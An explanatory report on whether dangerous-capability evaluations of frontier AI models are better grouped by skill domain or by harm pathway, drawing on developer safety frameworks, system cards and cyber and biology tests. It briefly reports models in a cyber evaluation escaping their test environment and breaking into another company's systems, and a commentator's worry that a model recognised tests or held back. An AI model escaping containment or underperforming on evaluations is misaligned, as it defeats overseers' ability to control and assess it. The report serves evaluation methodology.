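# Grouping dangerous capability evaluations by skill or by harm pathway

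## What does it mean to group evaluations by skill or by harm pathway?

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could lead to severe harm, such as attacks on critical computer systems, the making of biological or chemical weapons, or the manipulation of public opinion at scale. The companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models run these tests, as do government institutes and independent researchers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with more than 100 expert contributors, notes that companies and governments rely partly on such evaluations when they make decisions about releasing a model.

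Most evaluators group their tests by skill. They run a set of cyber tests, a set of biology tests and perhaps a set of persuasion tests, and give each set a score. Each of these fields of skill is called a capability domain. Evaluators can instead start from a harm. They name an outcome and an actor who might bring it about, list what that actor would have to accomplish along the way, and test what difference the model makes at each step.

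### Harm as a chain of stages

A harm pathway is the sequence of stages by which a given actor could get from intention to a given harm. Each stage must succeed before the harm can occur. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), draft guidelines from a body within the American standards agency NIST, describes harm to the public in similar terms. An actor often has to complete a chain of tasks, and a model helps with only some of them. The others may require physical infrastructure, a means of distribution, or difficult work in the physical world.

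A bottleneck is a stage that is hard or costly enough to limit how often the whole pathway succeeds. Help at a bottleneck can change what an actor is able to do, while help at an easy stage may only save some time. Finding the bottleneck takes expert judgement, which can be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a technical report from an industry body of leading AI developers, warns that a model may fail a test of one supposed bottleneck and still contribute to the harm in ways that nobody tested.

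A threat model describes who might cause a harm, by what pathway, with what resources and against what defences. In its guidelines, the U.S. AI Safety Institute uses a similar concept, the "threat profile", and asks developers to identify the actor, the chain of tasks, the relevance of the model's capabilities to each task, and the resulting harm. A single capability can belong to several profiles. For instance, a criminal organisation and a nation state might use automated discovery of software flaws in different ways, so the Institute treats them as distinct cases. For chemical and biological misuse, it describes three kinds of non-state actor: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little funding or training. It suggests rating each on scientific experience, available time, access to materials,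 and ability to get the most out of a model.

The same guidelines divide the barriers an actor faces into technical, operational and motivational ones. A model may readily lower a technical barrier, such as a gap in specialist knowledge, but it is less able to lower an operational one, such as a lack of facilities or equipment. Motivational barriers are easy to forget when discussing skills, but an actor who thinks a project is hopeless may never start it, and a model can make a complicated process seem more manageable.

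A pathway evaluation is a test or set of tests chosen to cover the stages of a stated harm pathway. A campaign-style pathway evaluation covers many stages in one continuous exercise. Evaluators in cybersecurity can use published frameworks of attack stages, but other fields may have fewer such frameworks.

### Capability, risk and marginal risk

The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines capability as the tasks something can perform, and how competently, in specific conditions. The conditions matter because the same model may solve a problem with the right software tools and fail without them. Risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. Studying the model alone isn't enough to determine risk, which also depends on who wants to cause the harm, what resources they have and what obstacles they face.

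Risk analysts have a standard way of setting this out. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed that to ask about a risk is to ask what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Every possible course of events then gets a triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequence, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. Engineers often work with a simpler quantity. In the notation of TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a university textbook, the expected damage from scenario *i* is

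E(dᵢ) = pᵢ · dᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of the scenario, usually per year, and dᵢ is the damage if it happens. The product is convenient but it discards information. One chance in ten of losing €10,000 and one chance in a thousand of losing €1 million both come to an expected €1,000 a year, though few people would prepare for them in the same way. The set of triplets keeps the two cases apart.

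To estimate risk from a score on a biology test, someone has to add a scenario in which the skill matters, an estimate of how often people would attempt it and succeed, and an estimate of the damage. A pathway evaluation starts with the scenario, but someone still has to estimate the likelihood and the damage. An evaluator who tests every stage carefully may still have no idea how many people would try.

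The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines marginal risk as the increase in risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. In terms of expected damage, it is the damage expected when actors have the model minus the damage expected when they have only what was available before. The U.S. AI Safety Institute points out that actors may already have tools that serve them better than a general-purpose model. An actor who was likely to succeed anyway also gains little from further help. A very capable model can therefore add little risk in one scenario, while a less capable model can add a good deal in another if it removes the last bottleneck for many people. The choice of baseline also needs care, because if evaluators compare each new model only with the one before it, each small increase may look acceptable while the total risk grows.

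Experiments can measure uplift, which is how much better people do with the model than with the tools they already have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the change in a user's capacity to cause harm when a frontier model assists, and argues that current evaluations rarely measure it. Researchers may recruit people to label a model's outputs as harmful or harmless, but they seldom test how much those people could do with the model's help. Uplift describes a change in performance at a task. Estimating marginal risk also requires the number of actors who would attempt the task, their chance of success outside the experiment, and the harm that would follow.

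### One model, two reports

Suppose that an evaluator tests one model and writes up the results twice, once under each arrangement.

The skill report has a chapter for each capability domain. The cyber chapter gives the share of security tasks that the model solved, alongside the figures for its predecessor and human specialists. The biology chapter makes the same comparison for questions about laboratory work, and the persuasion chapter makes it for changes in people's stated opinions. Each chapter ends with a score or a rating. A reader can see that the model has improved at cyber since the last version but barely improved at persuasion.

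The pathway report starts with an actor and a harm, say a small group with little training and a harm four stages away. At stage one, the model saves the group some time, but a search engine would have helped nearly as much. At stage two, the group succeeds far more often with the model than without it. The model makes no difference at stage three, which is the bottleneck. Nobody could safely test stage four, so the report relies on expert judgement. It concludes that the model brings this group closer to the harm but does not put it within reach. The evaluator then goes through the same stages for a well-funded organisation that solved stage three years ago. For that organisation, help at stage two could complete the pathway, or it could add nothing because the organisation already employs people who can do the work. To find out which, the evaluator would have to compare what the organisation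 can do with the model and without it.

| | Skill arrangement | Pathway arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A field of skill | An actor and a harm |
| Choice of tests | Tasks that represent the field | Tasks that represent stages of the pathway |
| Usual comparison | Earlier models, human experts | The same actor without the model |
| Result | A score or rating per domain | A finding per actor and harm |
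| Use on the next model | Same tests, new score | Evaluator must first check whether tools and defences have changed |

The skill report is easier to produce and repeat, and writing it doesn't require guessing who the attacker will be. The pathway report more directly addresses the question that worries people, but its value depends on its threat model, and it may miss harms that nobody thought to include.

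Real evaluations often mix the two. The Frontier Model Forum describes three common types of assessment. A relative capability assessment compares a new model with an older one, usually on standard question sets, and infers that the new model is safe if it is weaker than one already judged safe. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific ability whose absence, experts believe, now prevents the harm. A threat simulation assessment acts out a substantial part of a scenario from end to end, sometimes with novices who attempt the steps with and without the model. The first type is close to a pure skill score and the third is close to a campaign-style evaluation, but the Forum concedes that the line between bottleneck assessments and threat simulations is not always precise. Developers can start with the simpler relative comparison and move to more demanding assessments if it fails to rule out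 danger.

A pathway analysis has to explain, step by step, how the uplift from a model would reach an actor and end in harm; using the words "actor" and "uplift" is not enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' policies for managing severe risks, gave one developer 11% for risk modelling. That developer had defined a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by the uplift a model might give beyond tools such as internet search, but the reviewers also wanted the step-by-step causal account, which was missing.

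### Ladders and gates

Carter Musheno uses the image of a ladder and a gate to explain why the actor matters so much in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), a primer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The gate is the threshold beyond which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder represents the resources and expertise the actor can use to reach it. The actor already has some rungs, such as money, trained staff, materials, access or an audience, and AI may add others by supplying information, writing code or troubleshooting failures. A state may start near the top and a novice near the bottom, so the same new rungs leave them at different distances from the gate.

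In Musheno's examples, a model provides one step toward harm while other necessary steps are still missing. It can generate propaganda without supplying an audience that trusts the source, or explain uranium enrichment without supplying centrifuges. On this account, a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. It becomes significantly dangerous when it lets more people cause the harm, or substantially increases speed, scale, reliability or concealment.

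The actor can also be an AI model. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into systems at another AI company, Hugging Face. Musheno treats this as a case of models climbing much of the cyber ladder by themselves.

CSIS suggests that evaluators measure six things:

1. the harmful outcome, and the threshold at which it becomes feasible;
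2. the actor, and the ladder that the actor already has;
3. which bottleneck the model makes easier to pass, or takes away altogether;
4. how much faster, larger, more dependable or harder to detect the harmful activity becomes, and how much less skill it takes;
5. what people must still do themselves, and which physical obstacles are left;
6. whether defenders could gain from the same capability.

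A domain score might contribute to the fourth item. The first two have to come from a threat model, and the sixth requires looking beyond the attacker, because a model that finds flaws in software can also help the people who repair them. The list is a proposal in a primer, and no trial has tested whether evaluators who follow it make better forecasts.

The ladder picture also has limits, because a climber can often step over a missing rung but an actor cannot skip a stage that must succeed. The number of rungs AI adds is therefore a poor guide to danger if the bottleneck remains. The height of a gate represents only difficulty. Musheno says explicitly that it does not represent how bad the outcome would be, so describing a risk also requires a separate estimate of the consequences.

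### The kinds of test

Evaluators use a fairly small number of test types. In a question set, the model answers fixed questions, and evaluators check the answers against a key or have a grader mark them. A capture-the-flag task is a self-contained security puzzle that the model, or a person with the model's help, solves by finding a hidden piece of text. In an agent task, the model uses tools such as a command line or a code editor to work through many steps with little or no human oversight. An uplift study is an experiment that compares people who have the model with people who do not. In a red-team exercise, testers play the attacker to find out what could go wrong. A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or models can attempt a whole attack safely.

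Any of these can be used in either arrangement. The Frontier Model Forum mentions capture-the-flag tasks as a standard part of general cyber assessments and also, in specialised versions with expert baselines, as a way to test for a bottleneck. A question set can sample the whole of biology or test the knowledge required for one stage of a harm pathway. Even a cyber range can produce just a single cyber score, if the evaluator reports how far the model got but not who would attack such a network or how well its owners would defend it.

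Many tests use a proxy task, a safer or cheaper substitute for the task that matters. The U.S. AI Safety Institute distinguishes tasks by how closely they resemble real misuse. Some match it closely, and some are safe variants that demand the same capabilities. Others reproduce one step of the chain, draw on similar skills, or are much easier than the real task. The less similar tasks are more useful for ruling out danger than for establishing it, because a model that fails at one necessary step will probably fail at the whole chain, while success at that step leaves the rest untested.

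The two groupings can be compared on predictive validity, meaning how well a test result forecasts what later happens outside the test. There is good reason to doubt that skill scores predict real risk well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that benchmark results alone cannot reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk, and many benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that models score so high that the test no longer tells them apart. Pathway evaluations can also forecast badly, even when they are more realistic than a question set. The Frontier Model Forum calls extrapolation from even the most realistic simulations to numerical risk "fundamentally difficult", and notes that a well-run uplift study may give its participants the clear goal, the laboratory and the materials that a real attacker would have to obtain. Comparing the two groupings requires checking each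 kind of result against controlled experiments, simulated attacks and the record of real attacks.

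## How do developers and governments group their evaluations, and why?

Lists of dangerous AI skills are only a few years old. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues from AI companies, universities and non-profits, named nine capabilities that could make a general-purpose model dangerous. Three were means of attack: cyber-offence, weapons acquisition, and persuasion and manipulation. The other six were more general: deception, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, self-proliferation (a model's ability to copy itself and keep running outside its developer's control) and situational awareness (its knowledge of what it is and of whether someone is testing it).

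Shevlane and colleagues expected extreme harm to come from combinations of these capabilities, and noted that a model could get any it lacked from people or other AI systems. So the idea of a pathway was there from the start. But writing a test for each capability is much easier than writing one for every combination.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind used a shorter list. They tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four domains: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation, and self-reasoning, which is a model's ability to reason about itself and its own situation. Each domain had its own tasks and results. The team found no strong dangerous capabilities but flagged early warning signs.

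By then some companies had begun to tie decisions to such lists. Anthropic's original policy defined capability levels and matched each to a set of safeguards, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Anthropic committed to pause if it could not put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, tracked four categories: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

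Twelve companies had published policies of this kind by December 2025, when the evaluation organisation METR compared them in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Eleven of the twelve policies cover biological or chemical weapons in some form, and six cover automated AI research. Most entries in METR's table of the threat models each policy covers are names of fields, such as "Cybersecurity" or "Offensive Cyber Operations". Where companies have written down harm pathways, they appear in the wording of the thresholds.

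### Four developers' thresholds

Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February and has revised it several times since. The version that took effect in July has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known weapons and one for novel ones. Another concerns misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers did not intend, in settings where they could carry out serious sabotage. The last concerns AI that automates research and development.

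A model reaches the threshold for known weapons if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. For novel weapons, Anthropic describes nearly a whole pathway. The threshold is reached when a model can replace scarce expertise, so that a well-resourced team could get all the way from design to deployment without recruiting one of a small number of world-leading specialists. Anthropic's footnotes give the example of a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates from top programmes, and put the number of specialists at perhaps hundreds. They also specify that the harm would be at least comparable to that of COVID-19 and that the comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

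METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of the earlier version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but the 2026 table has no row for cyber or persuasion. Anthropic may still test for both, because the policy covers only the catastrophic risks that the company prioritises most and leaves the rest to other policies and research. Anthropic has also added Risk Reports, due every three to six months. On paper, these are organised by harm pathway, since in each one Anthropic must specify its threat models, give the evidence on capabilities and safeguards, and assess the risk that remains under each threat model.

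OpenAI sorts its tests more plainly by domain. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has a High threshold, for capabilities that significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and a Critical threshold, for those that could create a new kind of threat. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can be connected to equipment and do all the engineering work without human help.

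The Critical threshold for cybersecurity describes what the model can do, without specifying an attacker. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains it as the ability, given the right tools and access, to find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. However, OpenAI does keep a threat model for each category, which an internal advisory group must approve. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework, but its November system card still used the same categories and levels.

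Google DeepMind chooses which skills to test for by analysing pathways to harm. According to the excerpts in METR, version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, from 2025, covers CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, machine learning research and misalignment. To set a "Critical Capability Level", the company first analyses the main foreseeable paths by which a model could lead to severe harm, then identifies the smallest set of capabilities the model would need. The CBRN level for misuse refers to "reference scenarios" in which actors with low to medium resources get enough help to raise the expected harm to a severe scale.

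Meta starts from outcomes. The version of its Frontier AI Framework that METR compared covers only cybersecurity and chemical and biological risks. For each, Meta names catastrophic outcomes and the threat scenarios that might produce them. Meta says it will stop development if a model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios from end to end and it cannot mitigate the risk. The lower thresholds depend on how much uplift the model gives towards a scenario.

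Of the four, Meta's framework is the nearest to a pathway arrangement, but its scenarios vary considerably in length. Several describe an actor and one difficult task the actor must complete, such as carrying out complex laboratory work consistently. An evaluator would test that task much as they would test a biology skill. The outcome gives the evaluator a reason to choose that skill over the hundreds of others in biology.

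| Developer and version | What it tracks | Wording of thresholds | Persuasion or manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | Known and novel chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI; automated research | What a stated group could do with the model, or what the model could do itself | No threshold |
| OpenAI, version 2 (2025) | Biology and chemistry; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | High and Critical levels of capability, some with an actor and a baseline | Dropped in version 2 |
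| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 (2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine learning research; misalignment | Smallest set of capabilities sufficient for severe harm | Included |
| Meta (version in METR's 2025 comparison) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological risks | Whether the model enables a scenario that leads to a named outcome | Not covered |

### The disagreement over persuasion

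Persuasion was in the 2023 list and in Google DeepMind's 2024 tests. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, then dropped it, saying that "Persuasion category risks do not fit the criteria for inclusion". Under the five criteria listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the danger from a capability must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

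In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz finds this argument unconvincing. The old Critical threshold for persuasion described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief contrary to their own interests. Mowshowitz accepts that society as a whole has to deal with many aspects of persuasion, but does not think this relieves OpenAI of responsibility.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation in 2025. In METR's comparison of twelve developers, only Google DeepMind and the chipmaker NVIDIA list persuasion or manipulation.

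OpenAI's decision to take persuasion off its list rests on its view of where persuasion leads, how bad the result would be and whether anyone could undo it, which are all questions about a harm pathway. The companies could therefore agree about how persuasive their models are and still disagree about whether persuasion belongs on the list. Any company that takes a skill off its list has made a judgement about pathways, even if it has not published one. Experiments on influence campaigns could test OpenAI's judgement.

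### Rules and guidance from public bodies

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines the two arrangements. Companies can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always consider: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories must also develop scenarios and use them to model the risk, so a set of biology questions alone would meet only part of the Code's requirements.

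Capabilities also help define the risk levels used to make decisions about a model. The passage that METR reproduces requires signatories to define risk tiers in terms of model capabilities. They may add other measures, such as a model's propensities or an estimate of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. California's Senate Bill 53 similarly requires large developers to describe thresholds for identifying capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk.

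Such rules give developers a practical reason to keep domain scores, because it would be easier to show an official that a model stayed below a fixed mark than to show that their assumptions about an unknown attacker were right. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that under the California law, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document that uses its Preparedness Framework as the foundation for applying its approach to the California and EU requirements.

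The voluntary American guidance from NIST uses threat profiles and starts from the harm pathway, with separate appendices for chemical and biological misuse and for cyber misuse. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in China, published a framework with the consultancy Concordia AI in 2025, in which "red lines" mark intolerable risks and "yellow lines" mark early warnings. The accompanying technical report covers tests in seven areas, including cyber offence, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, and self-replication. Its chapters are organised by domain, but to classify a result the laboratory considers the environment in which people use the model together with the source of the threat and the capability that enables it.

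### How much of the pathway analysis is public?

The December 2025 review *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggests that outsiders usually cannot follow the chain of stages behind a domain label and check whether the tests covered the stages that matter. If every label had a published risk model, outsiders could make that check, and the choice of label would matter much less.

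The reviewers scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8%, for Cohere, to 34%, for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Risk modelling falls under risk identification, where the median was 16%. A company that combined the best practice of all twelve would have scored only 47% on risk identification. The reviewers wanted developers to use risk models to justify their thresholds, by showing why a given safeguard at a given level of capability would keep the remaining risk tolerable.

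They also found that most developers scored near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The frameworks focused on categories chosen in advance, such as CBRN and cyber offence.

These scores measure what companies have committed to in writing, so a developer may get no credit for detailed threat models it keeps internally. The review also predates Anthropic's 2026 rewrite, which requires Risk Reports to specify threat models. There can be good reasons to keep a detailed account of a biological threat private. But readers then have to take the resulting threshold on trust, whether it is based on outcomes, like Meta's, or on categories, like OpenAI's.

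### The biology tests for GPT-6.2

A system card is the document in which a developer reports its safety tests when it releases a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, covers two models, Astra and Sol. It follows the domain arrangement closely, with one section each for biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and self-improvement capabilities. The biology section divides its tests into those that assess the High threshold, those that assess the Critical threshold, and some that are only informational. The card covers threat modelling later, alongside the safeguards.

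OpenAI rated both Astra and Sol Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, according to the card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI rated only Astra High in self-improvement.

Some of the new biology tests each measure a single scientific skill, and Stephen Turner describes several of them in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). In Bio-Probe, the model reads about an experiment and a hypothesis and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have read the answers during training. In EUREKA-Bench, the model devises new computational methods for prediction problems in biology, which are graded separately for accuracy and novelty. OpenAI calls both tests exploratory.

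Another exercise is much closer to a sequence of stages. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated laboratory project on three harmless organisms that would take weeks in real life. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no guidance after the run started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-resourced facility. OpenAI says it does not yet have a threshold for concerning uplift on this test.

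OpenAI also invited two experts in pandemic science to question a version of Astra without its usual safeguards. They used minimal, open-ended prompts to imitate someone without specialised knowledge who is just starting to search for dangerous ideas. According to the card, as Turner quotes it, they judged the model weak at open-ended brainstorming about biological threats.

These results do not form a single pathway, because they concern different actors. The laboratory simulation assumes an excellent facility, while the experts were imitating a person who does not know the field. There is no result for either actor at the other's stage. The results still belong in the same biology section, because a section on a domain does not need to cover only one kind of attacker.

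OpenAI has organised a biology test by stage before. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) records that the long-form biology questions for GPT-5, an earlier model, covered five stages of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. These questions cover more of a pathway than the laboratory simulation does, but they require only written answers, while the simulation requires the model to carry out the work.

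### The case for grouping by skill

Probably the most practical reason for having a biology chapter is that biologists have to write the questions, judge the answers and notice when a plausible answer is wrong. They may also need to work in private. OpenAI's two pandemic experts did their testing in a secure environment and shared no details outside the group. This is easier to arrange for one team with one subject than for a large group drawn from several fields.

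But a specialist team can just as well work on a pathway if the pathway stays within its field. Every stage named in Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, for example, requires biological and chemical expertise. Problems start when no team covers a necessary stage. In the CSIS example of a model that can write propaganda but cannot supply an audience, a persuasion team could keep scoring the writing without anyone looking into the audience. The need for specialist teams is therefore a better reason to divide up the work than to report the results in the same divisions.

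Speed matters too. SecureBio, a non-profit specialising in biological risks, received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26, 2026, gave OpenAI preliminary findings four days later, and delivered its final report on November 13. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that the team already had its benchmarks and could run them on several versions of the model. Few organisations could recruit novices, train them and watch them work through a long laboratory task in that time. Anthropic's schedule reflects this difference. It publishes system cards with new models but plans a full Risk Report only every three to six months, with an extra analysis when it publicly releases a significantly more capable model.

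The SecureBio exercise also tested an early version of Astra with an outer layer of safeguards switched off. Unlike earlier models in the same condition, it rarely refused to help on a benchmark about evading biosecurity screening. OpenAI then supplied a new version that refused every request on the task. The finding concerned safeguards, and SecureBio saw no clear jump in biological capability. But using a fixed test made the change easy to spot, and OpenAI could act on it before release.

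Repeatable tests are not always cheap, however, and cheap ones are not always precise. Bio-Probe depends on experiments whose results nobody has published, so OpenAI will need new ones as the academics publish their work. It is also small. Suppose that a model simply got each of 21 independent items right or wrong. The standard error of its score would be

√(p(1 − p) / 21)

where p is its true success rate. At p = 0.5 that is about 11 percentage points, so a model could appear to gain or lose ten points by luck. Bio-Probe asks for probabilities, and its statistics will be different, but small sets of hard questions have this problem in general.

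A fixed scale also lets evaluators track models over time. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) rated the GPT-5.6 models High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra was rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in self-improvement, while its biology and chemistry rating had not changed. A reader can see what changed in a few seconds, whereas comparing two pathway reports would take longer.

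Ratings are a coarse way to do this, since everything between High and Critical gets the same label. Scores are finer but need interpretation. On the biology tests for GPT-6.2, Mowshowitz reads the results as a slight fall on the High tests and small net progress on the Critical ones, and worries that the model may have recognised the tests or held back. SecureBio also found mixed changes using different benchmarks. Once models beat every human expert on a test, higher scores can still be used to rank them but give no new information about whether they have caught up with experts. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model beat every human expert on all four knowledge benchmarks, as earlier OpenAI models had.

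Comparisons between companies are even weaker, because companies can use the same domain label for different questions. OpenAI measures how much a model helps novices compared with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, and for novel weapons Anthropic compares with the best models of 2023. Microsoft's rating depends on who receives the help, according to the excerpts in METR. Help for an expert with a known threat is Medium, while meaningful help for someone with a general science education is High. Two companies could therefore run the same test, get the same score and correctly report different ratings. A shared test makes models comparable, but sorting tests into domains does not guarantee one.

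A stronger argument for domain tests is that they give early warning. They can show that a skill is improving before anyone can use it to do harm. A pathway may be incomplete because one stage is still too hard, and an evaluator who waits for the whole pathway to work will discover the danger late. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical cyber threshold. Two weeks later, after more tests, OpenAI confirmed the rating and required stronger safeguards. The warning also led to new monitoring, which Constantin estimates requires about 20% extra computing.

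OpenAI had disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face in July, before it had rated any model Critical, so the warning did not precede all trouble. A warning also needs a threshold at which somebody acts, and the laboratory simulation for GPT-6.2 gives OpenAI a measurement without one. Testing the stages of a pathway one by one can also give early warning, and it shows the evaluator what is still missing. Skill tests have an advantage mainly when nobody has yet worked out the stages.

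The best argument for grouping by skill may be that threat models can only include the pathways their writers have thought of, whereas a general skill can turn out to serve others. OpenAI gives roughly this reason for EUREKA-Bench, saying that scientific creativity could open up dangerous lines of research that are hard to foresee. Anthropic makes a related point about automated research. It focuses its evaluations on AI research partly because that is easier to assess than research in other fields, and partly because faster AI progress could bring on all the other threats in its table. An evaluator who measures that skill does not have to predict which threat would come first.

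How well a list of capabilities covers unknown harms depends on what is on it. Planning and situational awareness, both among the nine capabilities of 2023, could contribute to almost any harm. Most domains in the 2025 and 2026 frameworks are tied to particular harms, such as biological weapons or cyberattacks. The main exceptions are AI research and the categories for misalignment. Developers chose the narrower domains because they already had a severe harm in mind, which makes the lists more relevant to known dangers and less useful against unknown ones. OpenAI's criteria also favor known dangers, since a company can hardly show that a capability poses a plausible and severe danger if nobody has yet imagined how it would cause harm.

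## What does a skill score leave out?

A domain score can give early warning, but someone still has to work out what it means for risk. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, argue that cybersecurity researchers often skip this step and treat success at a task as direct evidence of danger. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.) The two, who worked at the technology company Cisco, wrote in early 2025, so their evidence about attackers predates the AI agents of 2026.

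### Adoption and impact

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that a benchmark covers only part of the standard analysis of scenario, likelihood and consequence. Researchers identify a hazard when they choose a capability to test. The score helps them estimate how often attackers will misuse that capability, because attackers are more likely to use a model that works reliably. But attackers may adopt or ignore a tool for other reasons, and the score contains no information about consequences.

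Lukošiūtė and Swanda list four factors that affect whether attackers adopt a tool. Criminals who want money are likely to take up a tool that cuts their costs. Both criminals and states may want one that lets them attack many targets at once. Inexperienced attackers need one that is easy to use. All attackers will prefer a tool that helps them get past existing defences, or at least doesn't make them easier to catch.

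The impact then depends on who adopts the capability, whether it makes a new kind of attack possible, and whether it lets more people carry out attacks. A skilled group that wants to do great damage matters more than an opportunist with the same tool.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda wrote 100 requests for everyday technical help that an attacker might want from a chatbot, phrased so that the purpose wasn't obvious. Three models of the time each complied with at least 90% of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 55% correctly, GPT-4 52% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 33%. Lukošiūtė and Swanda rated the risk as moderate because of limits that these scores don't capture. The help sped up familiar techniques but didn't allow attacks on a much larger scale, and users still needed technical knowledge. The rating is their judgement, since they did not observe any attackers or measure how much time the help would save.

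Evaluators could add estimates of adoption and impact to a cyber score without regrouping anything. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, did something similar for a much milder harm, the cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized AI platform. They multiplied five numbers:

failure rate × share of relevant queries × chance of legal action × queries per year × average loss

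Their figures give 0.6% × 1% × 0.2% × 3.6 million × $31,591, or $10,000 a year to the nearest power of ten. Only the failure rate comes from a benchmark. The other figures can be estimated from court and platform records, but few comparable records exist for catastrophic attacks. A pathway evaluation would face the same shortage of data, even though its threat model specifies who the attacker is.

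### The phishing example

Phishing means sending messages to trick people into giving up passwords or money. Several studies have found that models can write effective phishing emails. These models are cheap and easy to use, they can write to many people at once, and their fluent text might get past spam filters, so one would expect attackers to adopt them quickly.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda looked for a rise in phishing attacks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded no notable increase in reported phishing from 2022 to 2023. The Anti-Phishing Working Group saw a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom's free domain name programme. The numbers seem to have stayed stable after that. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not the bottleneck.

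This is plausible, but the data are weak. The drop after Freenom's closure suggests that many attackers depended on free domains, but it does not show that writing was easy for them. The absence of a clear rise is better evidence, although total counts do not measure how many messages a model wrote or how often the messages worked. The number of attacks could stay flat even if the same number of emails fooled more people. Lukošiūtė and Swanda also allow that attackers may have been slow to adopt the technology, in which case the rise would come later and could appear only in attack records from 2025 onwards.

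Studies of how convincing a model's emails are may also be measuring a quality that some scammers don't want. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite a 2012 argument by the researcher Cormac Herley that scammers deliberately write obviously suspicious messages so that only the most gullible people reply.

Grouping by skill partly causes the bottleneck problem. An evaluator who had to list the stages of a phishing operation would probably have asked about domains and other infrastructure before running another test of writing. But Herley's point would apply to either grouping, because an evaluator could include "write the message" as a stage in a pathway and still grade the message for fluency.

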